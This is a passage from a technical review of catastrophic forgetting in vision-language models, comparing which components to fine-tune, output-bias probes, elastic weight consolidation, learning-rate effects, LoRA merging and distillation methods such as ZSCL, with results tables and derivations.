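| MLP gate and up | +30.5 | −4.2 | +27.1 | −2.1 |

Training the attention projections alone kept more than three quarters of the learning and nearly all of the general ability. Training the gate and up matrices kept 96% of the learning but lowered performance on the held-out benchmarks by 2.1 points.

The number of trained weights does not explain this pattern, although it would be consistent with the attention projections (about 0.8 billion weights) doing less harm than the MLP (5.7 billion). Training the gate and up matrices, which hold 3.8 billion weights, did little harm, while training the vision encoder, which holds only 0.4 billion, lowered performance by 10.8 points.

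These averages hide a strong effect of training order. In the default order, which ends with clocks, training the whole language model lowered the held-out score by 9.5 points. The mean drop over all three orders was 23.3 points, so the other two must have averaged about 30. One of those two ends with counting, which harmed general ability most when Zhu and colleagues trained the language model on each skill alone.

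They then ran the default order on two other model families, LLaVA-NeXT with an 8-billion-weight language model and Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion. Each table cell shows learning first and the held-out change second.

| Part trained | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +31.7 / −32.0 | +17.3 / −17.5 |
| Vision encoder and projector | +0.1 / −13.4 | +12.1 / −6.2 |
| Whole language model | +36.2 / −35.9 | +16.8 / −24.6 |
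| Attention projections | +28.3 / −7.7 | +16.1 / +0.6 |
| Whole MLP | +34.9 / −16.3 | +17.7 / −10.9 |
| MLP gate and up | +28.0 / −8.7 | +16.8 / −4.6 |

The ranking still holds, but LLaVA-NeXT lost 8 or 9 points of general ability even with the safest settings. When only attention was trained, its score on chart questions fell from 69.2% to 49.4%. Training the whole MLP gave LLaVA-NeXT the best final average on the five skills, 26.6 points above the start, compared with 21.9 for attention and 20.9 for the gate and up projections. A developer who cared only about the new skills would therefore have done better to train the whole MLP than to follow the advice.

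Zhu and colleagues also compared their two settings with four established remedies on LLaVA-OneVision: distillation, weight averaging, a mixture of experts and LoRA. Distillation trains the model to reproduce the outputs of its earlier version. Weight averaging blends the new weights with the original ones, and here the new weights made up 30% of the blend. The mixture of experts adds a trainable copy of each MLP and a small gating network that chooses between the copy and the original. All four remedies were applied to the MLPs, and all figures come from the end of the default order.

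| Method | Mean on five skills | Held-out mean | Training examples per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.9 | 76.4 | |
| Whole MLP | 72.0 | 72.8 | 1.44 |
| Attention projections | 66.6 | 76.5 | 1.46 |
| MLP gate and up | 73.4 | 76.2 | 1.45 |
| Distillation | 71.0 | 75.9 | 0.81 |
| Weight averaging | 70.3 | 75.9 | |
| Mixture of experts | 69.8 | 75.4 | 0.44 |
| LoRA | 60.8 | 72.2 | 1.27 |

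The gate and up setting scores highest on the new skills, though distillation and weight averaging are within about three points of it on both measures. LoRA may have done poorly partly because of its learning rate. Zhu and colleagues list a single rate for the language model, 0.000005. If they also used it for LoRA, it was a fortieth of the rate in the standard LLaVA-1.5 recipe for LoRA.

### The number-token probe

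Zhu and colleagues suspected that much of the forgetting was a bias towards the latest kind of answer. Their counting data always called for a number, so a model could lower its loss partly by making numbers more likely everywhere. They tested this with captions, where numbers are seldom needed:

1. Choose 38 number tokens, consisting of the digits and words such as "two" and "Seven".
2. Draw 100 images from a captioning dataset and keep the same 100 for every test.
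3. At several points during training on counting, have the model write a caption for each image, always taking the most probable next token.
4. Before each token, record the highest probability that the model gives to any of the 38.
5. Average these values over each caption, then over the 100 images.

With $C$ for the set of number tokens, $B$ for the set of images and $\hat{y}$ for the generated caption, the bias at training step $s$ is

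$$\text{NTB}_s = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{I \in B}\frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{j}\max_{v \in C}\, p_{\theta_s}(v \mid \hat{y}_{<j}, I)$$

The bias rose steeply when Zhu and colleagues trained the whole language model or the whole MLP, and held-out accuracy fell at the same time. It stayed near its starting value when they trained only attention, and it changed little when they trained the MLP with distillation. Across training steps and methods, the Spearman correlation between number bias and forgetting was 0.84. (Spearman's measure compares rankings, and a value of 1 would mean that the checkpoint with the most bias also forgot the most, and so on down the list.)

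The original model described one picture as "A pair of knitted boots with orange soles." After MLP training on counting, the caption was "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange." The model still recognised the boots and their colours, but it treated a request for a description as a counting question.

### Recovery without the old data

If forgetting is partly a bias in the answers, training on a task with different answers should undo some of it. In the default order, pathology comes after counting. When the whole language model was trained, the held-out average fell from 76.3% after birds to 66.4% after counting, then rose to 74.3% after pathology. The model could not have relearned to read charts or documents from pathology slides. The number bias rose after counting and fell after pathology.

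Qwen2.5-VL showed a more extreme version of this pattern. When the MLP was trained, the model's held-out average fell from 74.3% to 7.4% after the counting task and returned to 74.0% after the pathology task. Its score on AI2D, which has multiple-choice questions about science diagrams, went from 78.4% to 0.1% and then to 81.0%. Random guessing would have scored far above 0.1%, so the model must have been giving answers that were not among the options. Zhu and colleagues trained this model at four times the learning rate they used for the LLaVA language models, which may have made the swing larger.

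Attention-only training can also cause a temporary collapse in scores. On LLaVA-NeXT, the counting score under this method was 60.5% after the counting stage, fell to 9.9% after the text-reading stage, and recovered to 54.7% after the clocks stage. The skill had evidently survived the text-reading stage, though the low score made it look lost. Training only the vision encoder and projector of the same model cut the held-out average from 59.8% to 2.3% by the end of the counting stage, but the average recovered to 55.0% two stages later. The language model's weights never changed in that run, so a temporary collapse can happen without changes to the language model's MLP.

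Recovery was incomplete in most of these runs, and later stages could undo it. When the whole language model in LLaVA-OneVision was tuned, the held-out average fell again to 66.9% after the clock-reading stage. Zhu and colleagues attribute the unrecovered accuracy to new, subtler biases from the pathology data. A real loss of ability would cause the same shortfall, and a probe that tracks only number tokens can't distinguish between the two explanations.

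### What the correlation can show

A correlation of 0.84 is strong, but it does not establish that the number bias caused the drop in accuracy. Bias and forgetting both grow during training, so any third quantity that also grows, such as the total change in the weights, would correlate with each. Checkpoints from one run are also not independent observations. The probe covers only one skill and uses captions, whereas accuracy is measured on questions about charts, documents and photographs. Blocking the number tokens during those benchmarks and checking whether accuracy recovers would test the causal claim more directly.

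The experiments with frozen parts provide stronger evidence because they change something and observe the effect. Zhu and colleagues report that they had seen the recovery and the stability of attention training before they thought of output bias, so the hypothesis was partly built to fit those two results. They then predicted that the number bias would rise with forgetting and that freezing the down projection would reduce the loss. Both predictions held on LLaVA-OneVision.

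Their results for individual layers are more mixed. They measured how much each layer's additions had shifted the final token scores. In the later layers, the MLPs often contributed more than twice as much as attention, and the last four or five of the 28 layers accounted for most of the shift. As expected from this, training only the first 23 layers gave strong learning with much less forgetting. But training only the last five gave little of either. If those five layers could easily bias the output on their own, training them alone should have produced the shift. The shift seems to need changes in earlier layers as well, which the late MLPs then pass on to the output.

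Other experiments support the idea that a model can stop showing a behaviour before it loses the knowledge behind it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), small text-only models learned sequences from an artificial grammar and then trained on sequences that lacked some of its rules. They soon stopped producing sequences that used the missing rules, but could still interpret those rules in context until they had trained for much longer. Zhu and colleagues made one pass through each dataset, so their models may not have trained long enough for this slower loss to occur.

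*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes attempts to make LLaVA forget certain science questions. Of the questions the treated models then got wrong, they answered 25% correctly whenever the options appeared in a different order. The figure for a comparison model retrained without those questions was 6%.

### Damage beyond the answer format

In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) describe forgetting in terms of features, the individual properties that a network encodes in its internal vectors. Training can shrink the share of the vector space that a feature occupies, which makes the feature harder to recover. It can also leave the feature in place but disrupt the later computation that reads it. This second case falls between erased knowledge and a wrong answer format, and contrastive models are a good example of it.

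Fine-tuning damages CLIP even though it has no answer format to get wrong. *Continual Learning with Vision-Language Models via Semantic-Geometry Preservation* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared CLIP's similarity scores for images of old classes before and after the model learned new classes. The scores changed most for images that lay far from the text of their own class, near the boundary with other classes. This held across several datasets, model versions and training methods, including methods designed to preserve the match between images and texts.

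Their explanation starts from the training loss, which covers only the new classes and so does nothing to keep an old image close to its old text. Let $m$ be the similarity of an image to its old class minus its similarity to a new one, and let $P$ be the probability that the model picks the old class from this pair. A small change in $m$ then changes $P$ by about

$$\Delta P \approx \frac{1}{\tau}\,P(1-P)\,\Delta m$$

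where $\tau$ is CLIP's temperature. The factor $P(1-P)$ is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure, so the same shift moves an undecided image roughly 25 times as far. Images near the boundary also tend to share visual features with the new classes, which exposes them to larger shifts in the first place.

This harms anyone who relies on zero-shot classification, but the image encoder may still distinguish the old classes, since a new classifier trained on its vectors might separate them. In Masip and colleagues' terms, the feature may have survived but is no longer read correctly.

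Generative models can lose language skill when they are first trained on images. Srivastava, Harun and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning*, treat adding a vision encoder to a language model as sequential training, with text as the first task. They trained nine language models of up to 7 billion weights with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe and repeated text-only tests afterwards. Five models got worse overall and four improved. On average, scores rose 0.15 points on tests of language understanding but fell 5.31 points on the one test of text generation.

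The smallest model, with 160 million weights, lost the most on that test, 12.0 points, while two of the nine models improved slightly. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that language models with prior instruction training resist this forgetting better. This fits one of their two pairs of models, in which a 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model lost 8.1 points without instruction training and gained 1.0 with it. The other pair showed the reverse on text generation, where the instruction-trained Vicuna lost 2.0 points and plain LLaMA 2 gained 0.4.

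Some of the loss was reversible even here. When Srivastava and colleagues trained a 410-million-weight model on the visual tasks one at a time, its deficit on language tests was 12.2 points after general questions about images, 5.0 after reading text in images, and 7.7 after locating objects. They also tried softer training targets, which train the model to be slightly less than fully confident in each correct token and so shift its output distribution less. For the smallest model, this cut the language loss from 7.8 points to 2.8, as expected if output bias contributed. In the one-at-a-time sequence, however, softer targets made the final loss larger, at 10.9 points.

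### Theoretical bounds on forgetting

Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Contributions in Continual Vision–Language Models*, try to derive how much a contrastive model will forget from the relation between its image and text vectors. They define forgetting on domain $t$ as the rise in its loss after training on the next domain, and they bound it by

$$\mathcal{L}_t(\theta_{t+1}) - \mathcal{L}_t(\theta_t) \le -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i^{\min}\,\lVert\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rVert^2$$

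where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda_i^{\min}$ is the smallest curvature, in any direction of weight space, of the similarity between image $i$ and its correct text. The reasoning is that training on domain $t$ ends at a point where the loss is flat, so the effect of a small further move depends on curvature alone. Forgetting can then grow with the square of the distance that the weights travel.

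Sekeh and Wisell get this result by assuming that the normalising terms in the loss have no curvature, although they generally do. These terms are the sums over all candidate texts in the denominator of CLIP's probability formula, and because of them, raising one class's score lowers the probabilities of the others. The assumption therefore removes the competition between classes that makes boundary images so sensitive in He and colleagues' analysis.

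A second bound, for three domains learned in sequence, limits how much more the model forgets of the first domain than of the second. It uses the curvature of two cross-modal scores, which are the average cosine similarity between the first domain's images and the second's texts, and between the first domain's texts and the second's images. The bound requires the best weights for the different domains to lie within a fixed distance of each other, which is plausible for gentle fine-tuning. It also requires each text or image vector in one domain to be a scaled copy of a vector in the other. The vectors for a satellite photograph's caption and its counterpart for a pathology slide would then have to point in the same direction, differing only in length, which cosine similarity ignores.

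Sekeh and Wisell tested the theory by dividing COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, into five groups and comparing all 120 possible training orders. The worst order produced about 1.7 times as much forgetting as the best. The theory predicts less forgetting in orders with higher image-to-text similarity between successive groups, but the correlations were only −0.08 to −0.14, which would account for at most 2% of the variation. On a set of bird photographs the correlations were positive, from 0.16 to 0.25, contrary to the prediction. Sekeh and Wisell attribute this to the birds' similarity scores being nearly uniform. In these comparisons they kept CLIP frozen and trained only a small classifier on top of it, so the results provide little evidence about forgetting inside CLIP itself.

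## Limiting how far the weights move

Some remedies for forgetting limit how much fine-tuning changes the weights, without altering the data or the architecture. A developer can lower the learning rate, train fewer weights, or penalise changes to the weights that earlier skills depend on. These methods rest on the idea, found in *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023), that a model forgets when fine-tuning takes it too far from its pretrained version.

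### Why a smaller update should forget less

Let $\theta^*$ be the weights after training on an old domain $A$, and let $\delta$ be the change that training on a new domain $B$ makes to them. If the change is small, the loss on the old domain is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_A(\theta^*+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}_A(\theta^*) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

The gradient $g$ gives the slope of the old loss with respect to each weight, and the matrix $H$ gives the loss's curvature. If training on $A$ ended at a minimum, $g$ is zero and only the curvature term remains. That term is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature in any direction. For a fixed direction, the term grows with the square of the distance moved, so halving the distance cuts the increase in the old loss to a quarter.

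The direction of the move matters too. A long move can leave the satellite answers unchanged if the old loss is flat in that direction, but a short move in a steep direction ruins them. A pretrained model is also rarely at an exact minimum for any one skill, because its training balanced many skills. $g$ is then not zero, so even a tiny update changes the old loss in proportion to the update's length.

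### Elastic weight consolidation

James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in 2017. It lets training move the weights freely where the old loss is flat and holds them in place where it is steep. Nobody can store $H$ for a large model, since 7 billion weights would give it 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one curvature value per weight, and estimates it with a quantity called the Fisher information:

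$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

In words, the developer runs the old domain's inputs $x$ through the model, samples answers $y$ from its predictions, and measures how strongly each weight affects the log-probability of those answers. $F_i$ is the average square of that effect. To see why it can stand in for curvature, differentiate $\log p$ twice:

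$$-\frac{\partial^2\log p}{\partial\theta_i^2} = \left(\frac{\partial\log p}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2 - \frac{1}{p}\,\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial\theta_i^2}$$

When we average over answers drawn from $p$, the last term becomes the second derivative of the sum of all probabilities. That sum is always 1, so the term is zero and the average curvature equals $F_i$. $F_i$ matches the curvature of the old loss exactly only if the model's predicted probabilities agree with the real answers in $A$.

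Putting these values into the expansion, dropping the constant and adding the new domain's loss gives the EWC objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

With $\lambda = 1$, training with this penalty approximates joint training on both domains without the old domain's data, though in practice developers tune $\lambda$. If two weights have Fisher values of 100 and 1, then at $\lambda = 1$ moving the first by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss, while moving the second by the same amount adds 0.005. Training will therefore change the second weight unless changing the first helps far more with the new domain.

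The diagonal is the weakest part of the approximation because it treats each weight separately. Suppose the old answers depend only on the sum of two weights, each with curvature $k$. Raising one by $d$ and lowering the other by $d$ changes no answer, yet EWC adds a penalty of $kd^2$. Raising both by $d$ increases the old loss by $2kd^2$, but the penalty is still $kd^2$. If $n$ such weights all rise by $d$, the penalty is $n$ times too small. LoRA moves weights together by design, since it builds every column of its update from the same few vectors.

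EWC also gives little protection to the weights behind confident answers. For a choice between two answers, the curvature with respect to the gap between their scores is $P(1-P)$, the same factor that makes CLIP's boundary images so sensitive, and it is close to zero when the model is confident. A large enough change in the weights can still overturn these answers. The quadratic formula holds only near $\theta^*$, and the developer cannot tell from the formula when training has moved the weights too far for it to apply.

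EWC also needs examples from the old domain to compute $F$. Someone who downloads CLIP doesn't have access to its training data and has to substitute another dataset. Storing the Fisher values and the old weights also takes 28 gigabytes for a 7-billion-weight model, at two bytes per number.

There is little direct evidence for EWC in vision-language models. Durrani and Durrani (2026), in *Lifelong Learning in Vision-Language Models*, applied it to CLIP on four sets of captioned images, with a separate $\lambda$ for the image encoder, the text encoder and the layers that connect them. They report backward transfer of −0.23 for plain training, −0.12 for ordinary EWC and −0.05 for their own version, which is also meant to preserve the similarities between images and texts. However, the paper gives inconsistent figures for the reduction in forgetting (78% and 74%) and for the average accuracy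 of ordinary EWC (0.74 and 0.78).

 

A histogram of Fisher values in the paper also bears the label "simulated". Together these flaws make its figures weak evidence.

A related penalty has better support. *MCITlib* re-runs SEFE, a method by Chen, Cong and colleagues that penalises changes at the positions of the largest earlier updates. On the five domains from satellite to finance, SEFE improved backward transfer from −14.97 with plain LoRA to −8.13. Accuracy right after each stage stayed at 65.0%, so the model learned each new domain just as well. The original SEFE also varies the answer formats, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

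### The learning rate as a cause

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. AdamW, the optimiser used in the experiments below, rescales the gradients so that one step changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, tested how much this one setting matters. They turned ImageNet into multiple-choice questions. Every question asked for the class of the image and offered four options, and CLIP helped pick wrong options that resembled the right one. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-VL on these questions for one pass, about 80,000 steps, and then tested it on four combinations of familiar and new material:

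| | Familiar images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar question | ImageNet, ImageNetV2 | Flowers, cars, Caltech's object photographs |
| New questions | ImageWikiQA (facts about the pictured thing) | MMMU (exam questions), VMCBench (mixed questions) |

Before training, the model scored 80.1% on the ImageNet questions and 61.8% on new questions about new images. The next table shows the ImageNet score after training and the percentage-point change in the score on new questions about new images.

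| Part trained | Method and learning rate | ImageNet questions | New images, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Full, 10⁻⁵ | 91.56 | −33.64 |
| Language model | Full, 10⁻⁶ | 91.37 | −1.51 |
| Language model | LoRA, 10⁻⁴ | 91.08 | −2.97 |
| Vision encoder | Full, 10⁻⁵ | 91.08 | −2.76 |
| Vision encoder | Full, 10⁻⁶ | 90.96 | +0.49 |
| Projector | Full, 10⁻⁵ | 89.68 | −0.26 |
| Projector | Full, 10⁻⁶ | 86.86 | +0.05 |

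At the higher learning rate, fully tuning the language model reduced accuracy on the new material to 28.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A learning rate ten times lower prevented nearly all of this drop and reduced the target-task score by 0.19 points.

The expansion of the old loss makes this plausible. In these runs the learning rate rises briefly and then decays to zero, so 80,000 steps can move a weight by at most about 0.4 at a peak rate of 10⁻⁵ and 0.04 at 10⁻⁶. The actual distances are much shorter because steps partly cancel. A move a tenth as long in the same direction would raise the old loss by a hundredth as much. Many settings of a large network's weights also fit the new data about equally well, and small steps tend to reach one close to the start.

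However, how far the weights move also depends on the batch size and the number of passes over the data. *Routing-Based Continual Learning for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses 10⁻⁵ as its ordinary learning rate for full fine-tuning, but with 512 examples per step where Li and colleagues used 16, so one pass over the same data takes 1/32 as many steps. A developer who copies a "safe" rate from a paper without its batch size and number of passes may get a very different result.

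At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the pattern held for the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-VL, which gained 9.5 points on ImageNet and lost nothing on new questions about new images. LLaVA-1.5-7b lost 3.7 points on those questions, while its ImageNet score rose from 65.5% to 91.4%. Li and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-weight model on microscope images of blood cells and on frames from pituitary surgery. Its accuracy rose from 18.2% to 84.3% on the blood cells and from 25.6% to 51.3% on the surgery frames, and in both runs it lost less than a point on new questions about new images. After training on open-ended pathology questions, the model lost 3.4 points on MMMU's validation questions and 1.0 on VMCBench, but Li and colleagues do not report how much pathology it learned.

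### Familiar images with new questions

A low learning rate did not protect the model when it saw familiar images with new questions. ImageWikiQA shows pictures of ImageNet classes and asks for outside knowledge, such as a species' habitat. Li and colleagues report two incompatible results on it for full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. They list a gain of 1.06 points in their table of training settings, but in the text they report a fall from 53.35% to 42.95%, a loss of 10.40 points. The discrepancy was already in an early version, *Fine-tuning VLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, and remains in the March 2026 version.

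The table's column is probably mislabelled, because another table in the early version shows accuracy on familiar questions about new images rising from 86.80% to 87.87%, which matches the disputed gain up to rounding. If the label is wrong, the loss of 10.40 points is the correct result for ImageWikiQA, and the column's figure of −16.56 for the higher rate is the result for the flowers, cars and everyday objects.

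To find the cause of the loss, Li and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each ImageWikiQA question with the correct class name. For example, a question about where a bird lives might offer the bird's name as an answer. The original model's accuracy fell from 53.25% to 42.05%. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 42.95% to 5.55%, far below chance, because it kept choosing the class name. Li and colleagues call this task-specific overfitting, meaning that the model had learned to name what it saw in such pictures and ignored the question. In 2023, Zhai and colleagues had already described answers that ignored the question and attributed them to excessive fine-tuning.

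The distractor test shows that the model is strongly biased towards class names. It explains less about the original 10-point loss, because the ordinary questions do not usually offer the class name as an option. Some of that loss could still come from knowledge the model can no longer retrieve.

Mixing other data into the training set largely fixed the problem. Li and colleagues replaced half of the training examples with data from one of three sources. More flower pictures with the same classification question helped only a little. OCR-VQA, which asks about text in images, helped more, and LLaVA-665K, a broad collection of instructions, helped most. None of this required additional ImageNet pictures, so the variety of questions seems to matter more than the variety of images. They also varied the share of LLaVA-665K from 0 to 70%. With shares up to 50%, the ImageNet score stayed within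 about a point of the score from training on ImageNet alone. Raising the share to 70% did not further improve the ImageWikiQA score.

The mixing experiment does not show whether the score fell because the model became biased or because it lost knowledge, since including general data during training could prevent both. Briefly training the damaged model on OCR-VQA would be a better test. If its ImageWikiQA score recovered, the model must have kept the facts, because training on text in images is very unlikely to have retaught it facts such as where birds live.

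### The five-domain comparison

Li and colleagues then trained the same LLaVA-v1.5-7b model on Zhao and colleagues' five-domain sequence. In one version, they trained a new LoRA module for each domain and merged it into the model's weights before starting the next. In the other, they fine-tuned all the model's weights at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Neither version stored examples from earlier domains. The table gives final accuracy and includes the plain LoRA run from *MCITlib*, which uses the same base model and sequence.

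| Run | Satellite | Pathology | Driving | Science | Finance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.29 | 28.28 | 15.59 | 35.55 | 62.56 | 34.85 |
| Plain LoRA (Zhao and colleagues) | 26.75 | 25.76 | 0.79 | 18.69 | 70.44 | 28.49 |
| Plain LoRA (*MCITlib*) | 69.65 | 41.59 | 25.43 | 40.88 | 87.45 | 53.00 |
| Merged LoRA (Li and colleagues) | 77.20 | 58.97 | 51.43 | 47.44 | 90.24 | 65.06 |
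| Full tuning, 10⁻⁶ (Li and colleagues) | 79.10 | 61.22 | 52.36 | 50.52 | 91.29 | 66.90 |

With merged LoRA, satellite accuracy was 77.59% right after the satellite stage and fell by only 0.4 points after training on four more domains. With full tuning, satellite accuracy rose by two points over the same period. Zhao and colleagues' method, which keeps a separate module for each domain and stores 20 examples from each to train a router, ended at a mean of 67.3%. Full tuning at a low learning rate came within half a point of that with no router and no stored data.

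The 50-point gap in satellite accuracy between merged LoRA and the benchmark's LoRA baseline is harder to interpret because Li and colleagues copied the baseline's scores from Zhao and colleagues instead of running it again. Zhao and colleagues list training settings for their own method but none specifically for the LoRA baseline. If the baseline used those settings, neither the number of passes over each dataset nor a lower learning rate can explain the gap. The passes were the same, with three for pathology, two for science and one for each of the others, and merged LoRA's learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ was four times the listed rate. Its rank was 8, compared with the listed 128.

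*MCITlib*, which shares authors with the benchmark, used plain LoRA at rank 32 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, with the same number of passes. Satellite accuracy ended at 69.65%. This closes about 85% of the satellite gap and two thirds of the gap in the mean, without merging. The baseline's collapse evidently comes from one training setup, not from LoRA in general.

 

Merging may account for much of the rest, which is largest for driving and pathology. *Progressive Multimodal Alignment for Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes the usual baseline as one set of low-rank matrices that every domain updates in turn. When training changes such a pair by $\Delta B$ and $\Delta A$, the weights change by

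$$(B+\Delta B)(A+\Delta A) - BA = \Delta B\,A + B\,\Delta A + \Delta B\,\Delta A$$

Without a merge, $B$ is no longer zero when training on the second domain begins, so each step on $A$ also moves the weights, in directions that the earlier domain used. After a merge, the old product is part of the fixed matrix and the new $B$ starts from zero, which makes the first steps smaller. Li and colleagues did not report a run without merging, so this remains a hypothesis. They also used a different code library and changed how the scoring script recognises multiple-choice science questions, though the scoring change could affect only the science column.

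### What LoRA gives up in exchange for retention

LoRA limits the number of directions in which a matrix can change, but not how far it can move. At a high enough learning rate, a low-rank update can be large, and once merged it changes nearly every entry of the matrix. In both of Li and colleagues' comparisons, full tuning at a rate of 10⁻⁶ learned more than LoRA. It also either retained more general ability or ended with higher scores in every domain. They ran LoRA at only one rate in each comparison, so a better-tuned LoRA might close the gap.

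A low rank can also restrict learning. Zhao and colleagues varied the rank of their separate modules, which training on later domains cannot overwrite. Raising the rank from 8 to 256 increased accuracy from 47.5% to 54.5% on science and from 60.1% to 63.3% on pathology, but by less than a point on satellite images. Merged LoRA at rank 8 ended at 47.4% on science, almost the same as the separate module at that rank, so its shortfall there seems to come from limited learning rather than forgetting.

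*MCITlib* tests a more extreme case, ModalPrompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only short prefixes for the input. With the standard number of passes on the five domains, ModalPrompt forgot nothing, but its accuracy right after each stage averaged 53.9%, compared with 65.0% for plain LoRA. Ten passes per dataset raised its accuracy right after each stage to 61.8%, still with almost no forgetting, and its final mean was nearly 9 points above plain LoRA's. On a second benchmark of six datasets, the same extra training raised the final mean only to 60.7%, slightly below plain LoRA's 61.2%. Weaker learning reduced ModalPrompt's accuracy on that benchmark about as much as forgetting reduced LoRA's.

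### Whether forgetting is "overstated"

In an early version of their paper, Li and colleagues wrote that for vision-language models "catastrophic forgetting is largely not a problem". By March 2026 they had softened this to say that concerns about it are "often overstated". Their results support the milder claim for some published baselines. So do the results in *MCITlib*, where plain LoRA ended 18 points above the original model on the five domains and 30 points above it on the six datasets. Its accuracy still fell 15 and 19 points respectively from the level it had reached right after each stage.

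The two-by-two test covers models of 3 and 7 billion weights, one fine-tuning task at a time, and almost only multiple-choice questions. Li and colleagues told the models to answer with a single letter so that answer formats would not confuse the results. As a result, the test cannot detect one of the main ways generative models fail after fine-tuning, which is answering in the wrong format. A model that scores well on MMMU might still answer a request for a caption with an option letter. The five-domain sequence does mix formats, and the driving score of 51.4% after the finance stage is good evidence that a gentle update can preserve them. But nobody tested that sequence's final models on general abilities, and five stages are few for a system that its owners update monthly.

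The earlier component experiments by Zhu and colleagues partly fit the learning-rate explanation. They trained LLaVA's language model at 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the rate that Li and colleagues found safe, and saw large losses. But with the rate unchanged, the loss still varied widely with the order of the tasks. The data evidently matter too, and a rate that is harmless for naming objects may be harmful for counting them.

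*Model-Dowser* (2026) reports severe forgetting in LLaVA and NVILA, another generative model, once fine-tuning reaches the deeper layers of the language model, and finds existing remedies ineffective or inconsistent there. Its own method resembles EWC in scoring how much each weight matters to the pretrained model's general ability, and then trains only a sparse selection of weights. Unlike EWC, it computes the scores without any data, so it doesn't need examples of the old domain. A comparison with full tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ would show how much of that forgetting could be prevented without a special method.

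## Keeping the new model close to the old one: distillation and weight averaging

Limiting weight changes protects old skills only indirectly, because users depend on the model's outputs rather than its weights. Distillation constrains the outputs directly by training the new model to match the predictions of a frozen copy of the earlier model during fine-tuning. Weight averaging is simpler and usually happens after training.

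### The distillation loss

Researchers call the frozen copy the teacher and the model in training the student. For an image $x$ and a candidate text $c$, let $\bar p_c(x)$ be the teacher's probability and $p_c(x)$ the student's. With $n$ images, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{x}\sum_{c}\bar p_c(x)\,\log p_c(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary loss on the new domain and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the constraint. The second term is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. It needs no labels, so a developer can compute it on any images and texts. For a generative model, the candidates are the possible next tokens.

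The temperature $\tau$ in CLIP's probability formula determines how much the unlikely texts affect the loss. Suppose the teacher gives an image similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 to "forest", "harbour" and "motorway". At a temperature of 0.01, the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and less than 0.01%. If the student raised the similarity for "motorway" to 0.22, the loss would barely increase, because the probability of "motorway" would still be only 0.03%. At a temperature of 0.05, the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, and the same change would raise that of "motorway" to 12.9%. A higher temperature therefore preserves more of the teacher's ranking among the unlikely texts. If the temperature is too high, all texts become about equally likely and the loss hardly changes when the student's similarities do.

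Adding the same amount to every similarity leaves the probabilities unchanged, so this loss preserves relative similarities and lets the vectors themselves move.

### ZSCL and the choice of inputs

*Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models* set the pattern for contrastive models with a method called ZSCL. Its teacher is the original CLIP at every stage. The distillation loss runs in both directions, comparing each image with many texts and each text with a batch of images. (The published formula has the teacher's and student's probabilities swapped. Taken literally, it would push the student to put all its probability on the teacher's favourite text.)

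Zheng and colleagues varied the images and texts used for distillation and ran the whole MTIL sequence of 11 datasets each time. The standard setting used 100,000 ImageNet photographs and the 1,000 ImageNet class names. Transfer measures accuracy on datasets the model has not yet been trained on, and Last measures the final model's accuracy on all 11.

| Distillation inputs | Transfer | Last |
|---|---|---|
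| None (plain fine-tuning) | 44.6 | 77.3 |
| ImageNet photographs and class names | 56.8 | 83.0 |
| Images from the current dataset instead | 56.7 | 80.2 |
| Flower photographs instead | 54.7 | 80.8 |
| Class names from the current dataset instead | 51.8 | 82.0 |
| Class names from all earlier datasets instead | 54.0 | 83.7 |
| 1,000 random sentences instead | 58.7 | 83.8 |
| 13,000 web captions instead | 58.9 | 84.0 |

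The choice of images made little difference to zero-shot ability. Images from the current dataset preserved it as well as ImageNet did, but the final model scored 2.8 points lower on the trained datasets, perhaps because the two losses then pull the same images in different directions. The choice of texts mattered more for Transfer, but random sentences worked nearly as well as real captions even though they didn't describe the images, presumably because they fix each image's position relative to many scattered points.

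Replacing the original CLIP as the teacher with the model from the previous stage, which has already drifted, lowered Transfer to 53.9 and Last to 80.7.

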